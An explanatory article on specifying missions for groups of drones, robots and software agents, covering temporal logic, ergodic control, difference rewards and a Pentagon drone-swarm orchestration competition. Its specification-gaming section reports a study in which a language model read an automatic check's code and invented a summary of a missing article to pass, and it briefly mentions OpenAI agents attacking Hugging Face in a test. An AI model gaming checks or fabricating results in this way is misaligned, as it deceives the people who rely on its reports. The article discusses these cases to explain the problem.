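# Controlling Groups of Autonomous Units and Specifying Their Goals

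## Why directing a group is harder than directing one machine

In engineering, controlling a group of autonomous units means getting several robots, vehicles or software agents to carry out one task as the people responsible for it intended. A unit is any one of these machines or agents that chooses its own actions within limits that people set. A group is several units that people intend to serve one mission. The mission is what those people want the group as a whole to achieve and what it must not do.

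Nobody can give a machine a mission directly, because much of the mission consists of assumptions that its owners have never put into words. The units act on a specification, which is the written form of a mission or goal, such as a formula, a score, a map or an instruction. With a single robot, there is one specification to get right and one machine to watch. With a group, someone also has to turn the written mission into a goal for each unit. The units then get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work, and an order that suits any one of them may be a bad order for all of them at once.

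Such groups are in ordinary use in 2026. The robotaxi company Waymo has 4,000 driverless cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Amazon runs more than a million warehouse robots and says that DeepFleet, a set of AI models that coordinates their traffic, has cut the fleet's travel time by 10% (Infobae, 2026, *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos*). Armed forces operate groups of aerial drones and uncrewed boats. Software companies run teams of language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks by writing text and issuing commands to a computer. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

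Many groups depend on local rules, by which each unit acts on what it senses or hears nearby, without a view of the whole group. An example is "keep 50 metres from the nearest drone". As the units interact, they produce emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that no unit's rule specifies. A traffic jam that forms without an accident is an everyday example.

The usual methods of specification do not cover emergent behaviour. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a survey of open problems from a British research programme, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) point out that an engineer can specify each robot's properties in the conventional way, but the group's performance depends on what emerges between the robots. They list as unsolved the problem of writing a specification for the whole group and then using it to build, check and monitor the group. They add that most conventional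 processes assume requirements are complete, precise and fixed before the system starts work, an assumption that does not fit a group that adapts as it runs.

People also disagree about what counts as a swarm. In the strict sense, a swarm is a large group of interchangeable units that follow local rules, but many people use the word for any set of robots that moves together. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, illustrate the disagreement with a light show in which some 400 drones form a picture of a bird. Engineers tend to call the show a swarm because the coordination succeeds, while biologists and psychologists tend not to, because they look at how the picture was formed. Vega and Nowzari agree that the process determines whether a group is a swarm, and they note that an onlooker can learn little about the process from the result. For example, six robots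 circling a point at equal spacing look the same whether each is chasing the robot ahead of it or replaying a stored path. If one robot is removed, the other five will leave a gap if they are replaying stored paths, but will probably adjust if they are chasing each other.

### Who decides what

Under central control, one computer or person tracks the whole group and tells each unit what to do. Under distributed control, each unit decides what to do using its own sensors and messages from its neighbours.

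Central control makes the group's behaviour easier to state in advance, because somebody has explicitly designed it, but it also makes the group depend on one machine and the links to it. Distributed control removes that dependence. Abeywickrama and colleagues name robustness, flexibility and scalability as the properties people want from a robot swarm. The drawback of distributed control is that nobody has written down the group's behaviour.

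Vega and Nowzari argue that engineers need systems that adapt but can still be predicted, and that a system without emergent behaviour like that of a starling flock is likely to be inflexible. They propose adding guidance from above to a swarm whose behaviour is reliably reproducible, as when a single sheepdog guides a flock of sheep. They had not yet seen an engineered system with a similar design. Looser mixtures, in which a centre decides some things and the units decide the rest, are much more common. Each Waymo car steers itself, for example, but a safety committee at the company restricted freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026, after cars had entered construction zones.

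### Twelve drones and one walker

In this invented example, a walker has gone missing in hill country. The rescue team has twelve drones, one operator and one landing pad, and has divided the map into a ten-by-ten grid. A drone takes three minutes to search a square. The team uses a group of drones to save time. One drone would need 300 minutes to search all 100 squares. Twelve drones sharing them as evenly as possible (eight drones take eight squares each and four take nine) finish in 27 minutes, not counting the flights out and back.

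The team's intent can get lost at four points between the team and the hillside. Each failure below comes from a separate version of the invented search, and in all of them every drone works perfectly.

A written mission can leave out part of what the team intends. The team wants to find the walker, but the mission it writes is "search every square once". After 27 minutes, the operator's screen shows that all 100 squares have been searched, and the drones fly home without finding the walker. The mission did not account for the walker moving. The walker kept moving throughout the search and, twelve minutes in, crossed from a square that no drone had reached into one that a drone had just left.

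Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the opposite problem with a warehouse robot. Its specification required that it never hit a wall. The tool meant to generate the robot's program had no information about walls, so it allowed for the worst case, in which walls move and strike the robot, and reported that no program could meet the requirement. A person would have assumed, without noticing, that walls stay where they are. Here the missing assumption meant that the tool produced no program, which takes an engineer an afternoon to sort out, whereas in the invented search it led to a false all-clear.

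Each unit's goal can also fail to match the mission. In this version of the invented search, the drones pick their own squares, and each drone earns one point for every square it photographs, even if another drone photographs it too. All twelve drones work around the landing pad because those squares take the least flying. Each drone ends with nine points, for a total of 108, but the group has covered only 30 of the 100 squares.

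Even if the goals are sound and no two drones share a square, the group can still behave in ways nobody intended. The invented drones now have a local rule to avoid collisions by hovering whenever another drone is within 50 metres. Two drones meet above a ridge, and each hovers, waiting for the other to leave. A third drone on the same line comes within range and hovers too, followed by a fourth. One third of the group has now stopped searching, although none of the rules contains an instruction to stop. Testing the drones one at a time, however thoroughly, would never have revealed this.

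The last difficulty lies between the operator's command and the group's response. An order that one drone could follow safely can fail when the whole group follows it at once. In the invented search, the weather turns and the operator sends one command for all twelve drones to return and land. They reach the pad together, each with eight minutes of battery left, but the pad can take only one drone a minute. Eight land, and the other four run out of power and come down in the trees.

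A single drone in place of the twelve would avoid the double counting, the stand-off above the ridge and the queue at the pad. It would still make the mistake about the moving walker, because that mistake doesn't depend on the number of drones.

### Gaming, malfunction and mistaken commands

Specification gaming means satisfying a specification as written in a way its authors did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard example. Researchers used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, to train a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

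Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to the description of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm may even make gaming worse, since it can find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. This is a good reason to distinguish gaming from malfunction, because more capable machines may well break down less, but there is no reason to expect them to game less. Surprising behavior is not necessarily gaming, though. The Go program AlphaGo astonished experts with move 37 against Lee Sedol, but the move served exactly the purpose its designers intended.

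*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on whatever measure evaluates the work. In one experiment, a language model had to complete a set of tasks, each described in its own file, one of which was empty. The model had information that a loose automatic check would look for an answer to every task in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found that the article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read the code of the check, and made up a summary. All the leading models in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of its eight settings. Giving models an explicit way to give up on a task lowered the rate substantially, but not to zero. Most of these models date from 2025, so the rates are no guide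 to the newest systems, but the empty-file experiment is a clear example of gaming outside a training run.

The difference between the two definitions matters for groups. Krakovna and colleagues ask whether the intended outcome came about, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ask whether anybody intended the action. In the invented search where the walker moved, the first definition would count the failed search as gaming, even though the drones searched each square exactly as the team meant them to. The second definition is more useful here because the fault lay in the mission itself, and calling the search gaming would blame how the drones carried it out.

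Any failure raises two questions. The first is whether the unit did what its specification, as written, required. If it did not, the unit malfunctioned. If it did, the second question is whether the specification's writers intended the unit to do it that way. If they did not, the unit gamed the specification. If they did, and the result was still bad, the unit correctly followed a mistaken command. A "command" here can be a written mission or a standing rule as well as an order given on the day.

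All of these can look the same to the operator. Suppose the walker in the invented search is lying in square 57, but the screen shows that square as clear. Perhaps the drone's camera failed and its software recorded a black picture as a completed search, which is a malfunction. Perhaps the drone was scored on squares photographed per minute and took the picture from too high up for a person to show in it, which would be gaming. Or perhaps the operator had ticked off the square by mistake, and the drone correctly skipped it. A new camera fixes only the first problem. The second needs a different score, and the third needs a better way to catch the operator's mistakes.

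Of the four hypothetical failures above, only the double counting around the pad is gaming. In the other three, the drones responded correctly to a mistaken mission, rule or order, and two of those mistakes existed only because there was more than one drone. This is a typical difficulty in directing groups, because the group can fail even when an inspection of each unit finds nothing to repair.

Real failures do not always fit one category. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists two causes joined by "and/or". The software failed to recognise the construction zone, and/or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is a malfunction, but the second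 is harder to classify. If the cars had been given that order of priorities, they followed it, and the mistake was in the specification. Calling it gaming would also require evidence that driving between the cones scored well by the software's own measure, and the filing offers none.

In the filing, Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect because they ran the same driving system. A group of copies can fail in the same way at once, whereas independent machines would fail one here and there. Seven cars made the same mistake on the same day. The repair was also uniform. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, and thirteen days later every car capable of driverless operation had the new version.

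## Writing the mission down

One possible cause of the Waymo recall was a ranking of priorities, which somebody has to write. People who direct a group commonly specify what they want from it in one of four ways. They define a score for the group to maximise, write a formula in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about time), shade a map to show where the units should spend their time, or give an instruction in ordinary language. Each makes some parts of a mission easy to state and others awkward or impossible.

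### A score to maximise

A score gives a number to each possible outcome, and the units, or the software that plans for them, look for the behaviour with the highest number. Scores suit the parts of a mission where more is better, such as squares searched or battery saved. In the invented search, the team could award the group one point for each different square that any drone searches. This removes the incentive to crowd around the landing pad, because a second photograph of the same square earns the group nothing. (Turning the group's score into a score for each drone is a separate problem.)

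Prohibitions are harder to express. Suppose the team also wants at least two drones within radio range of the operator, and deducts half a point for every minute in which there are fewer. With three minutes left, twelve squares remain, all behind a hill that blocks the radio. Ten drones could search ten of them while two stay in range, for ten points. If all twelve go, the group earns twelve points and loses one and a half, for a higher total of 10.5. The team meant to forbid losing contact, but the group still scores higher by losing contact whenever the extra squares are worth more than the deduction. A penalty of 1,000 points would prevent this here, because the whole search is worth only 100, but somebody has to make that comparison for every pair of terms in the score.

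A score also ranks plans without showing whether the best one is good enough. If the best plan scores 60 points, the team still has to decide whether searching 60 squares is acceptable. The score may also measure the wrong thing. Squares searched per minute is easy to count, for example, but the walker's family wants the walker found. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that developers often specify machine-learning applications by measures of optimisation and efficiency when they should start from what the people affected need.

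### A formula about time

A temporal-logic formula divides behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, with no prices. The most common version, linear temporal logic, starts from simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "drone 4 is over the ridge". It joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and adds operators for time. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, a method for planning the work of several learning agents, use these three:

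- F p, or "eventually p": p is true at some moment, now or later.
- G p, or "always p": p is true now and at every later moment.
- p U q, or "p until q": p is true at every moment before q first becomes true.

For the invented search, let s₁ mean "a drone is just completing its search of square 1", and so on up to s₁₀₀. The requirement that every square is eventually searched is then

F s₁ ∧ F s₂ ∧ … ∧ F s₁₀₀

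The position of the F matters because the similar-looking formula F (s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ … ∧ s₁₀₀) requires drones to complete all 100 squares at the same moment, which would take 100 drones.

For the radio requirement, let r₁ mean "drone 1 is within radio range of the operator", and so on up to r₁₂. "At least two drones always stay in radio range" becomes

G (at least two of r₁, …, r₁₂ are true)

The English sentence can be read in two ways, and writing it as a formula means choosing one. This formula lets the drones take turns, as long as two of them are in range at every moment. If the team meant that the same two drones should stay in range throughout, perhaps because only those two carry a relay, it needs a different formula. Twelve drones make 66 possible pairs, and the stricter formula requires at least one pair to stay in range throughout: G (r₁ ∧ r₂) ∨ G (r₁ ∧ r₃) ∨ …, with one term for each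 pair.

"Until" can also mislead. In the standard logic, "no drone is in the gorge until the helicopter has left" also requires the helicopter to leave. If it stays in the gorge all day, the formula is false even if every drone kept out. An engineer who wants only the prohibition has to add "or no drone ever enters the gorge".

"Eventually" has no deadline, so a drone satisfies F s₅₇ no matter how late it searches square 57. Some versions of the logic therefore attach a time limit to each operator. *Robotic Swarm Control from Spatio-Temporal Specifications* (Haghighi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2016) gives an example in which a swarm must keep out of a danger zone throughout. Within 30 seconds it must form a checkerboard in one quarter of the map and gather in one of several marked squares in another, in either order, holding each formation for at least three seconds. It must then gather in an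 upload area, and the whole mission must end within 40 seconds. Designing a score that produces the same behaviour would be laborious.

Deadlines also let the team deal with the walker who moved. The team could require the drones to search every square again at least once every ten minutes. But searching all the squares once takes 300 minutes of drone time, so doing it every ten minutes would take 30 drones. With twelve, the task is infeasible, meaning that the units cannot complete it within their rules. The team would rather learn this from a planning program before take-off than during the search.

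To handle near misses, Haghighi and colleagues also attach a number to each formula, positive when the group's behaviour satisfies it and negative when the behaviour violates it. For "at least two drones in range", the number is the count of drones in range minus two. For "always", it is the value at the worst moment, and for several requirements joined by "and", it is the lowest of their values. If the count drops to one in minute nine, the radio requirement scores −1 for the whole flight, even if more drones are in range the rest of the time. When no plan satisfies the formula, the planner can look for the plan that comes closest. When many plans satisfy it, the planner can choose the one with the least movement. It is sensible to put whatever the group must or must not do in the formula and use a score to choose among the plans that remain.

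Planning for a mission specified this exactly can take a lot of computation. Each of the 100 squares is either searched or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states of progress, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Many planning tools turn a formula into an automaton, a chart of every stage of progress and every step between stages. Guo and colleagues point out that this chart can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and that adding units multiplies it further. Their method avoids building the full chart by breaking the formulas into sequences of small tasks of the form "reach this while avoiding that". A central planner samples combinations until it finds a compatible set. Each unit then carries out its share using a learned policy, which is a trained rule for choosing actions.

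Guo and colleagues prove that any plan the planner returns meets the formulas, and that if a plan exists, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as sampling continues. They report that their system did substantially better than earlier methods on navigation tasks that were not in its training. The proof covers only the plan, so a learned policy can still fail to carry it out. Neither the proof nor the policy can correct a formula that specifies the wrong goal.

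### What "the group reaches region D" means

"Reaches region D" is clear for a single robot but has at least three readings for a group. Guo and colleagues add two counting operators to the logic to distinguish these readings. Sync requires at least a given number of units to meet a condition at the same moment. Async requires at least that many units to meet it, but not necessarily at the same moment. In the table, D is a clearing in the walker's hills, and d₁ means "drone 1 is in D".

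| Reading | Formula | Counting operator | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | F (d₁ ∧ … ∧ d₁₂) | Sync, 12 of 12 | One moment with all twelve drones in D |
| Each at some time | F d₁ ∧ … ∧ F d₁₂ | Async, 12 of 12 | Twelve visits by twelve different drones |
| At least one | F (d₁ ∨ … ∨ d₁₂) | Sync or Async, 1 of 12 | A single visit by any drone |

The meaning the team intends depends on why it wants drones in the clearing. If the team wants to shelter the drones from a storm, it needs all of them there at once. If the clearing holds a marker for adjusting cameras, each drone has to visit, but preferably not all twelve at the same time. One drone is enough to drop a radio to the walker. Some tasks need a number in between, such as locating a phone signal if that takes three drones overhead at once.

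The operators can also express limits. Guo and colleagues suggest putting "not" in front of Sync to cap the number of factory robots working on the same object at the same time. The radio requirement can be written the same way, as a rule that eleven or more of the twelve drones are never out of range at once.

Other languages settle the question by allowing only one reading. In *Automatic Control Synthesis for Swarm Robots from Formation and Location-based High-level Specifications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues define a region's symbol as true when at least one robot is in it. This keeps formulas independent of the number of robots, which may change during a task. In one example, some robots must repeatedly visit region 1 while others form a triangle in region 2. The robots must also repeatedly form diamonds around targets in both regions while covering region 3, and none may ever enter region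 4. Their software produced a six-state plan in 0.655 seconds, and they demonstrated the approach on 20 ground robots and in simulation with 16 aerial and 8 ground vehicles.

"At least one" is the weakest reading for a goal but the strictest after "never". If it is never true that at least one robot is in region 4, no robot ever enters it. The reverse is true of "all at once". If a team defines "the group is in the gorge" as all twelve drones being there, then "the group is never in the gorge" still allows up to eleven drones in at a time.

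Haghighi and colleagues instead count the robots in each cell of a grid. A formula can require, say, at least three robots in a given cell between minutes five and ten. Because formulas refer only to these counts, they cannot require every robot to visit a given cell at some time. One robot that visits a cell twelve times produces the same counts as twelve robots that each visit once.

### Formulas that hold because nothing happens

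The team also wants any drone that finds the walker to stay there and tell the operator. It writes "whenever a drone sees a person, it hovers and reports":

G (sees → (hovers ∧ reports))

The arrow means "if … then". In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so a drone that never sees anyone cannot make the formula false. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. Twelve drones would satisfy the formula this way if they kept their cameras pointed at the sky or never took off.

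The problem may never come up with drones that fly a fixed pattern with the camera on. It matters more for units that learn, since methods like that of Guo and colleagues train policies to maximize the probability that the formulas hold. Suppose the team's other formula requires a search of every square within 30 minutes. A drone that sees a person has to stop and hover, which puts the deadline at risk. A drone that takes its pictures from too high up to spot anyone never has to stop, so it has a better chance of satisfying both formulas if the software counts those pictures as searches.

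Engineers sometimes want this behaviour from a formula. Chen and colleagues allow a goal such as "form a diamond around the target in region 1". Taken strictly, this goal is impossible when region 1 has no target, and the mission would stall, so they count it as achieved when the robots form the diamond anywhere in the region. That is reasonable for the planner, but an operator who sees "diamond around target: done" cannot tell from it whether there is a target.

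Small differences in how a prerequisite is defined can determine whether a task is required at all. Guo and colleagues have two operators for prerequisites, and one of their examples is a guard robot that inspects an area before another robot enters. EachReq requires an inspection before every separate entry, so no inspection is needed if no robot ever enters. Req requires an inspection even if no robot enters, and no robot may enter before it. A team that chooses between the two by how they sound may make the inspection optional without noticing.

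The team can check for this problem mechanically. It takes a planned or recorded flight that satisfies the formula, replaces the second half of the formula with a statement that is never true, and tests the flight again. If the flight also satisfies "whenever a drone sees a person, it is both airborne and on the ground", then the original formula held only because no drone saw anyone. The team can then add the missing requirements, such as a maximum height and a working camera for any square that counts as searched. It can also make the formula depend on where people are, by requiring a report whenever a person is in the square that a drone is searching. Nobody can check this version during a real search, because nobody knows where the walker is, but the team can check it in training by hiding a volunteer in square 57.

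### A shaded map

Formulas suit conditions that are either met or not, but much of what a search leader knows is a matter of degree. The walker is probably near the stream, perhaps on the ridge, and almost certainly not on the cliffs. The operator can express this as a target distribution by shading a map to show what share of its time the group should spend in each place. Engineers call this method ergodic control, after the mathematical term for a motion whose time in each region matches a given distribution.

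*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a touchscreen that works this way. The operator paints areas to explore in blue and areas to avoid in green, then presses a button to send the drawing to every unit. The software gives blue areas the value 1 and green areas 0. If the drawing contains both colours, unpainted areas get 0.5. The software then scales the values into a distribution.

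In the invented search, suppose the operator paints 30 squares along the stream blue and ten cliff squares green, and leaves 60 unpainted. Twelve drones flying for 30 minutes have 360 minutes of flight time in total. Dividing this time in proportion to the squares' values gives each blue square six minutes, each unpainted square three and each green square none. A full search of a square takes three minutes, so the drones search each unpainted square once and each blue square twice.

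The drones turn the drawing into motion by repeatedly comparing where they have been with where the map says they should have been. The software breaks both patterns down into waves of different widths, much as an audio program breaks a sound down into pitches. Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, an earlier account of the method, measure the mismatch as

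E = q Σ Λₖ (cₖ − φₖ)²

Here φₖ is the strength of wave k in the drawing, cₖ is its strength in the record of where the group has spent its time, and Λₖ is a weight that makes broad waves count for more than fine ones. The constant q only sets the scale. When E is zero, the group has divided its time in the same proportions as the drawing, to the level of detail the waves can represent. Each unit chooses the movement that lowers E for the whole group, and a separate path planner steers the unit around obstacles.

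The drawing doesn't depend on the number of units, because cₖ is an average over all of them. It sets shares of the group's time, which add up to one for five drones or fifty. The units exchange only their cₖ values, which give each a rough record of where the others have been, so nobody has to divide the map into plots. If a unit loses contact, it works towards the same drawing by itself.

To test this, Meyer and colleagues sent one drawing, with two areas to explore and two to avoid, to simulated groups of 10, 25 and 50 ground vehicles. In all three, the mismatch fell to near zero after about 1,200 seconds. In another run, a simulated electromagnetic pulse disabled every unit in one of two target areas. The mismatch jumped, some of the survivors moved across, and it fell again without a new command. (The text gives the size of that group as 50, a caption as 25.)

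There is less evidence from the field. In December 2019, the researchers used a tablet to command four rovers at a trial in OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Hardware faults reduced the four to two, and the remaining pair adjusted. The rovers also kept covering the area during long network outages. The researchers had not predicted this and could offer only an intuitive explanation, that a desired pattern of coverage changes slowly, so old information stays useful. These demonstrations show that the method runs on real machines, but they do not show whether it reduces an operator's work compared with other ways of giving commands.

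When a command does not depend on the number of units, a shortage of units can also go unnoticed. If six of the twelve search drones fail at the start, the operator's drawing is still valid and the mismatch can still fall to zero, but each unpainted square gets only a minute and a half, half the time a proper search takes. In Meyer and colleagues' test, with tags scattered over the simulated map, 50 units found more tags in 900 seconds than 25 did, and 25 found more than 10 did, although all had the same drawing. The team therefore needs to know how many minutes each square received, as well as how well the proportions match.

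The conversion from paint to numbers can also surprise an operator, because adding one stroke of green to an all-blue drawing changes the value of every unpainted area. The software gives these areas a value of 0.5 when the drawing contains both colours, but a random value below 0.001 when it contains only blue. Without the ten green cliff squares, the other 70 squares would share about 25 seconds of the 360 minutes of drone time, if the drones followed the numbers exactly.

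Marking an area green also only lowers the share of time drones spend there. It doesn't keep them out, because a drone that crosses the cliffs in ten seconds hardly changes the shares. The drawing loses fine detail too, because the software keeps only ten wave strengths in each direction. On a ten-by-ten map, the finest of those waves runs from crest to trough in about one square, so the edge of a narrow no-fly strip blurs into its surroundings. A hard prohibition therefore belongs in a formula or in the path planner. A single drawing also can't express order or simultaneous presence, such as searching the stream before the ridge or keeping two drones in range at every moment.

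### An instruction in ordinary language

A search leader can tell another rescuer to "check the stream first, stay clear of the helicopter, and come back if the wind picks up". This short instruction contains a priority, a prohibition and a condition. The rescuer would understand all three and fill in the missing details, such as how close to the helicopter is too close and how much wind counts as "picking up".

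Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Rule 163 of the British Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible "but do not cut in", without giving a distance. Learners spend much of their driving lessons on such special cases, and driving tests check that people interpret them in the same way. A machine needs either that interpretation written out or a program that can supply it.

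Language models make the second option more plausible, and the US military is paying to develop it. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy opened a competition worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) described it as a software layer that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by many kinds of vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Warfare Group, wanted commanders to use plain language about "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of menus or programming. He also wanted the human to keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why.

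The demand arises because commanders cannot spare a soldier for each drone, as Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* explains. One earlier Navy demonstration of grouped uncrewed vehicles used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another followed a choreographed routine. Companies in the new competition must coordinate different drones from different makers. The competition runs in sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one is eliminated. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a plan of five phases over six months, from software development to real-world tests. The later phases include target acquisition and eventually engagement.

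OpenAI's reported part is narrower. In February, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. They said it would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder reported that several defence officials wanted the same limit for generative AI in general. It also reported that SpaceX and xAI were working together on the entire project.

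Limiting a model to translation matters because the model then has no control over a drone's movements once the order has gone out. But it still has to choose what the order means. If a commander says "get the group to the clearing", that could mean that all the drones must be there at once, that each must get there at some time, or that at least one must get there. The drones will carry out whichever meaning the model picks, so a model that only translates can still send eleven drones to the wrong place.

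The competition has taken longer than the six months given in The Decoder's account. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress but no results, which it will publish when the challenge is complete. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the entries went through live tests, and that evaluators considered whether the software reduced the operator's workload and could connect different kinds of vehicle. Ten months after the launch, the challenge has produced no public figure for how often an entry translates an order correctly.

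### Checking the translation

A model's accuracy on single orders could overstate its accuracy on whole missions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model translates 95% of instructions correctly and that its mistakes are independent. It would then translate a ten-instruction mission entirely correctly about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The operator has to check the whole mission under time pressure, usually without being able to read temporal logic.

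The software can read the order back to the operator as a check, but this works only if it builds the sentence from the formula. If it just rewords what the operator said, "get the group to the clearing" becomes "moving the group to the clearing", which is just as ambiguous. A sentence built from the formula would be "at least one drone will enter the clearing at some time, with no deadline", which an operator can reject at a glance.

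Examples are probably even better, since people are good at recognising a wrong outcome that they failed to rule out in words. Before take-off, the software could show the operator two or three short flights that satisfy the formula and one that narrowly violates it. For the clearing, it might show a single drone passing over in minute four while the other eleven stay away, and ask whether that counts. One example should always be the flight in which as little as possible happens, so that the operator can see whether the mission would be satisfied if all twelve drones stayed in their boxes.

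An operator can check a shaded map visually. Meyer and colleagues' touchscreen can lay the converted distribution over the map, so the operator sees the numbers the units will act on as well as the painted strokes. This would reveal the near-empty squares left by an all-blue drawing. During the run, a second picture shows where the group has spent its time. Previewing the full flight is harder for large groups. Meyer and colleagues found that simulating every unit together with its on-board computer took too much processing to be practical for hundreds of units. A team in a hurry might have to preview a dozen drones and infer what a hundred would do.

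## Giving each unit a goal that serves the mission

A mission for the whole group leaves open what each unit should do. "Search all 100 squares" is a complete order for twelve drones together, but it doesn't specify where drone 7 should fly next. The people responsible can give each unit its own score and let it find actions that raise that score. They can also assign tasks directly, through an auction among the units or a central planner.

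Scores matter most for units that learn by trial and error. In a group, the score people care about depends on what all the units did. Engineers use the term credit assignment for working out how much each unit contributed to that score.

### Three ways to score a drone

Three drones from the invented search form a group whose score, G, is the number of different squares they have searched between them. Drones A and B both search squares 1 and 2, and drone C searches square 3, so G is 3.

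The team could give every drone the group's score, which is 3. It could give each drone its own count of squares, which is 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Or it could use the difference reward, which is the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that drone. For drone i, this is

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all without i)

Without A, the group would still have searched three squares, because B also searched squares 1 and 2. A's difference reward is therefore 3 − 3 = 0, and so is B's. Without C, nobody would have searched square 3, so C's reward is 3 − 2 = 1.

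Now suppose B goes to squares 4 and 5 instead, which raises G to 5.

| Score | A, B, C before | A, B, C after B moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group's score for everyone | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Own count | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Difference reward | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

B's own count is the same in both cases, so a drone scored only on its own count has no reason to leave squares that another drone is already searching. This is why the drones in the earlier example crowded around the landing pad. B's other two scores rise by 2, the same amount the group gained.

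The difference reward always behaves like this when one drone changes its plan and the others keep theirs. G(all without i) is the score of a search in which drone i takes no part, so drone i can change its own reward only by changing G(all), and the reward and the group's score rise or fall by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), give the more general rule that a unit's score stays aligned with the group's if it equals G minus any quantity that does not depend on the unit's own action. They call one family of such scores the "Wonderful Life Utility", after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him.

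The guarantee does not cover several drones changing their plans at once. If A and B both respond to their zero rewards by moving to squares 4 and 5, G is still 3, but nobody searches squares 1 and 2. The difference reward also does not divide the group's score into shares. The first set of rewards adds up to 1, although the group searched three squares. If an operator concluded from the zeros that A and B were both dispensable and grounded them, the group would lose two of those three squares.

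### Why a shared score is hard to learn from

Giving every unit the group's score also keeps each unit aligned with the group, and it needs no extra calculation. But every other unit affects that score too. Suppose that in one training round B moves to squares 4 and 5, adding two squares, while the other drones overlap on three more squares than before. The group's score falls by 1, so B's learning program treats a good move as a bad one. B's difference reward still rises from 0 to 2, because the extra overlap lowers both terms of the formula equally.

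This problem grows with the size of the group. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to paying employees in stock options, which usually works better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

A shared score also allows free-riding, in which a unit receives the group's reward while contributing little. If a drone stays in its box while the others search three squares, it receives the same 3 points as they do, and its learning program reinforces staying in the box.

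In simulations, the difference reward did much better than a shared score. Wolpert and Tumer describe a game in which each player chooses one night of the week to visit a bar, and the evening is less enjoyable if the bar is too empty or too crowded. The players' total enjoyment could be orders of magnitude higher with a difference reward than with the shared score. Wolpert and Tumer also simulated a data network. Routers with a difference reward carried substantially more traffic than conventional routers, which send each packet by the route that looks quickest for it, regardless of the bottlenecks this creates.

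Instead of subtracting the score the group would get without the unit, a designer can subtract the average score the group would get if the unit behaved as usual. Suppose B is equally likely to choose squares 1 and 2 or squares 4 and 5. With A and C fixed, the group scores 3 if B duplicates squares 1 and 2, and 5 if it adds squares 4 and 5. The average is 4, so B receives −1 for the first choice and +1 for the second. Wolpert and Tumer report that subtracting a baseline close to this average almost always gives far better group scores than removing the unit. They use a fixed approximation because B's usual behaviour changes as it learns, so an exact average would keep changing B's goal during training.

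No choice of baseline fully solves the problem because, as Wolpert and Tumer note, the units' scores cannot in general all be both aligned with the group's score and unaffected by other units. In the search, a drone's own count is unaffected by the other drones but is misaligned with the group's score. Giving every drone the shared score fixes the alignment, but the other drones' actions then add noise to each drone's score.

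### What the difference reward leaves out

The team also has to calculate what the group would have scored without the unit. This is easy for the search, because a drone's difference reward is the number of squares that only it searched, and the team can count those in the flight log. With a more complicated score, the team may need a model of the whole group.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes a simulated team that had to spread out over landmarks on a ten-by-ten grid without colliding. When the program calculated the difference rewards from the true scoring rule, the agents always learned to do well. If a neural network has to learn the scoring rule instead, it may fit the situations in its training but be inaccurate in new ones. The agents may also settle into poor behaviour before the network becomes accurate enough to correct them.

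Tasks that need several units at once are a problem for difference rewards, even when the rewards are calculated exactly. Suppose the walker needs a rescue kit that only two drones together can lift, and delivering it is worth 10 points. If A flies to the kit alone, the group's score does not change, so A's difference reward is 0 and it has missed the chance to search other squares. If B joins it, each receives 10. Neither has a reason to go first. While the drones are still learning by trial and error, they can discover this reward only if both try the kit in the same round. If each tries it independently in one round out of 100, both will try it together once in 10,000 rounds on average.

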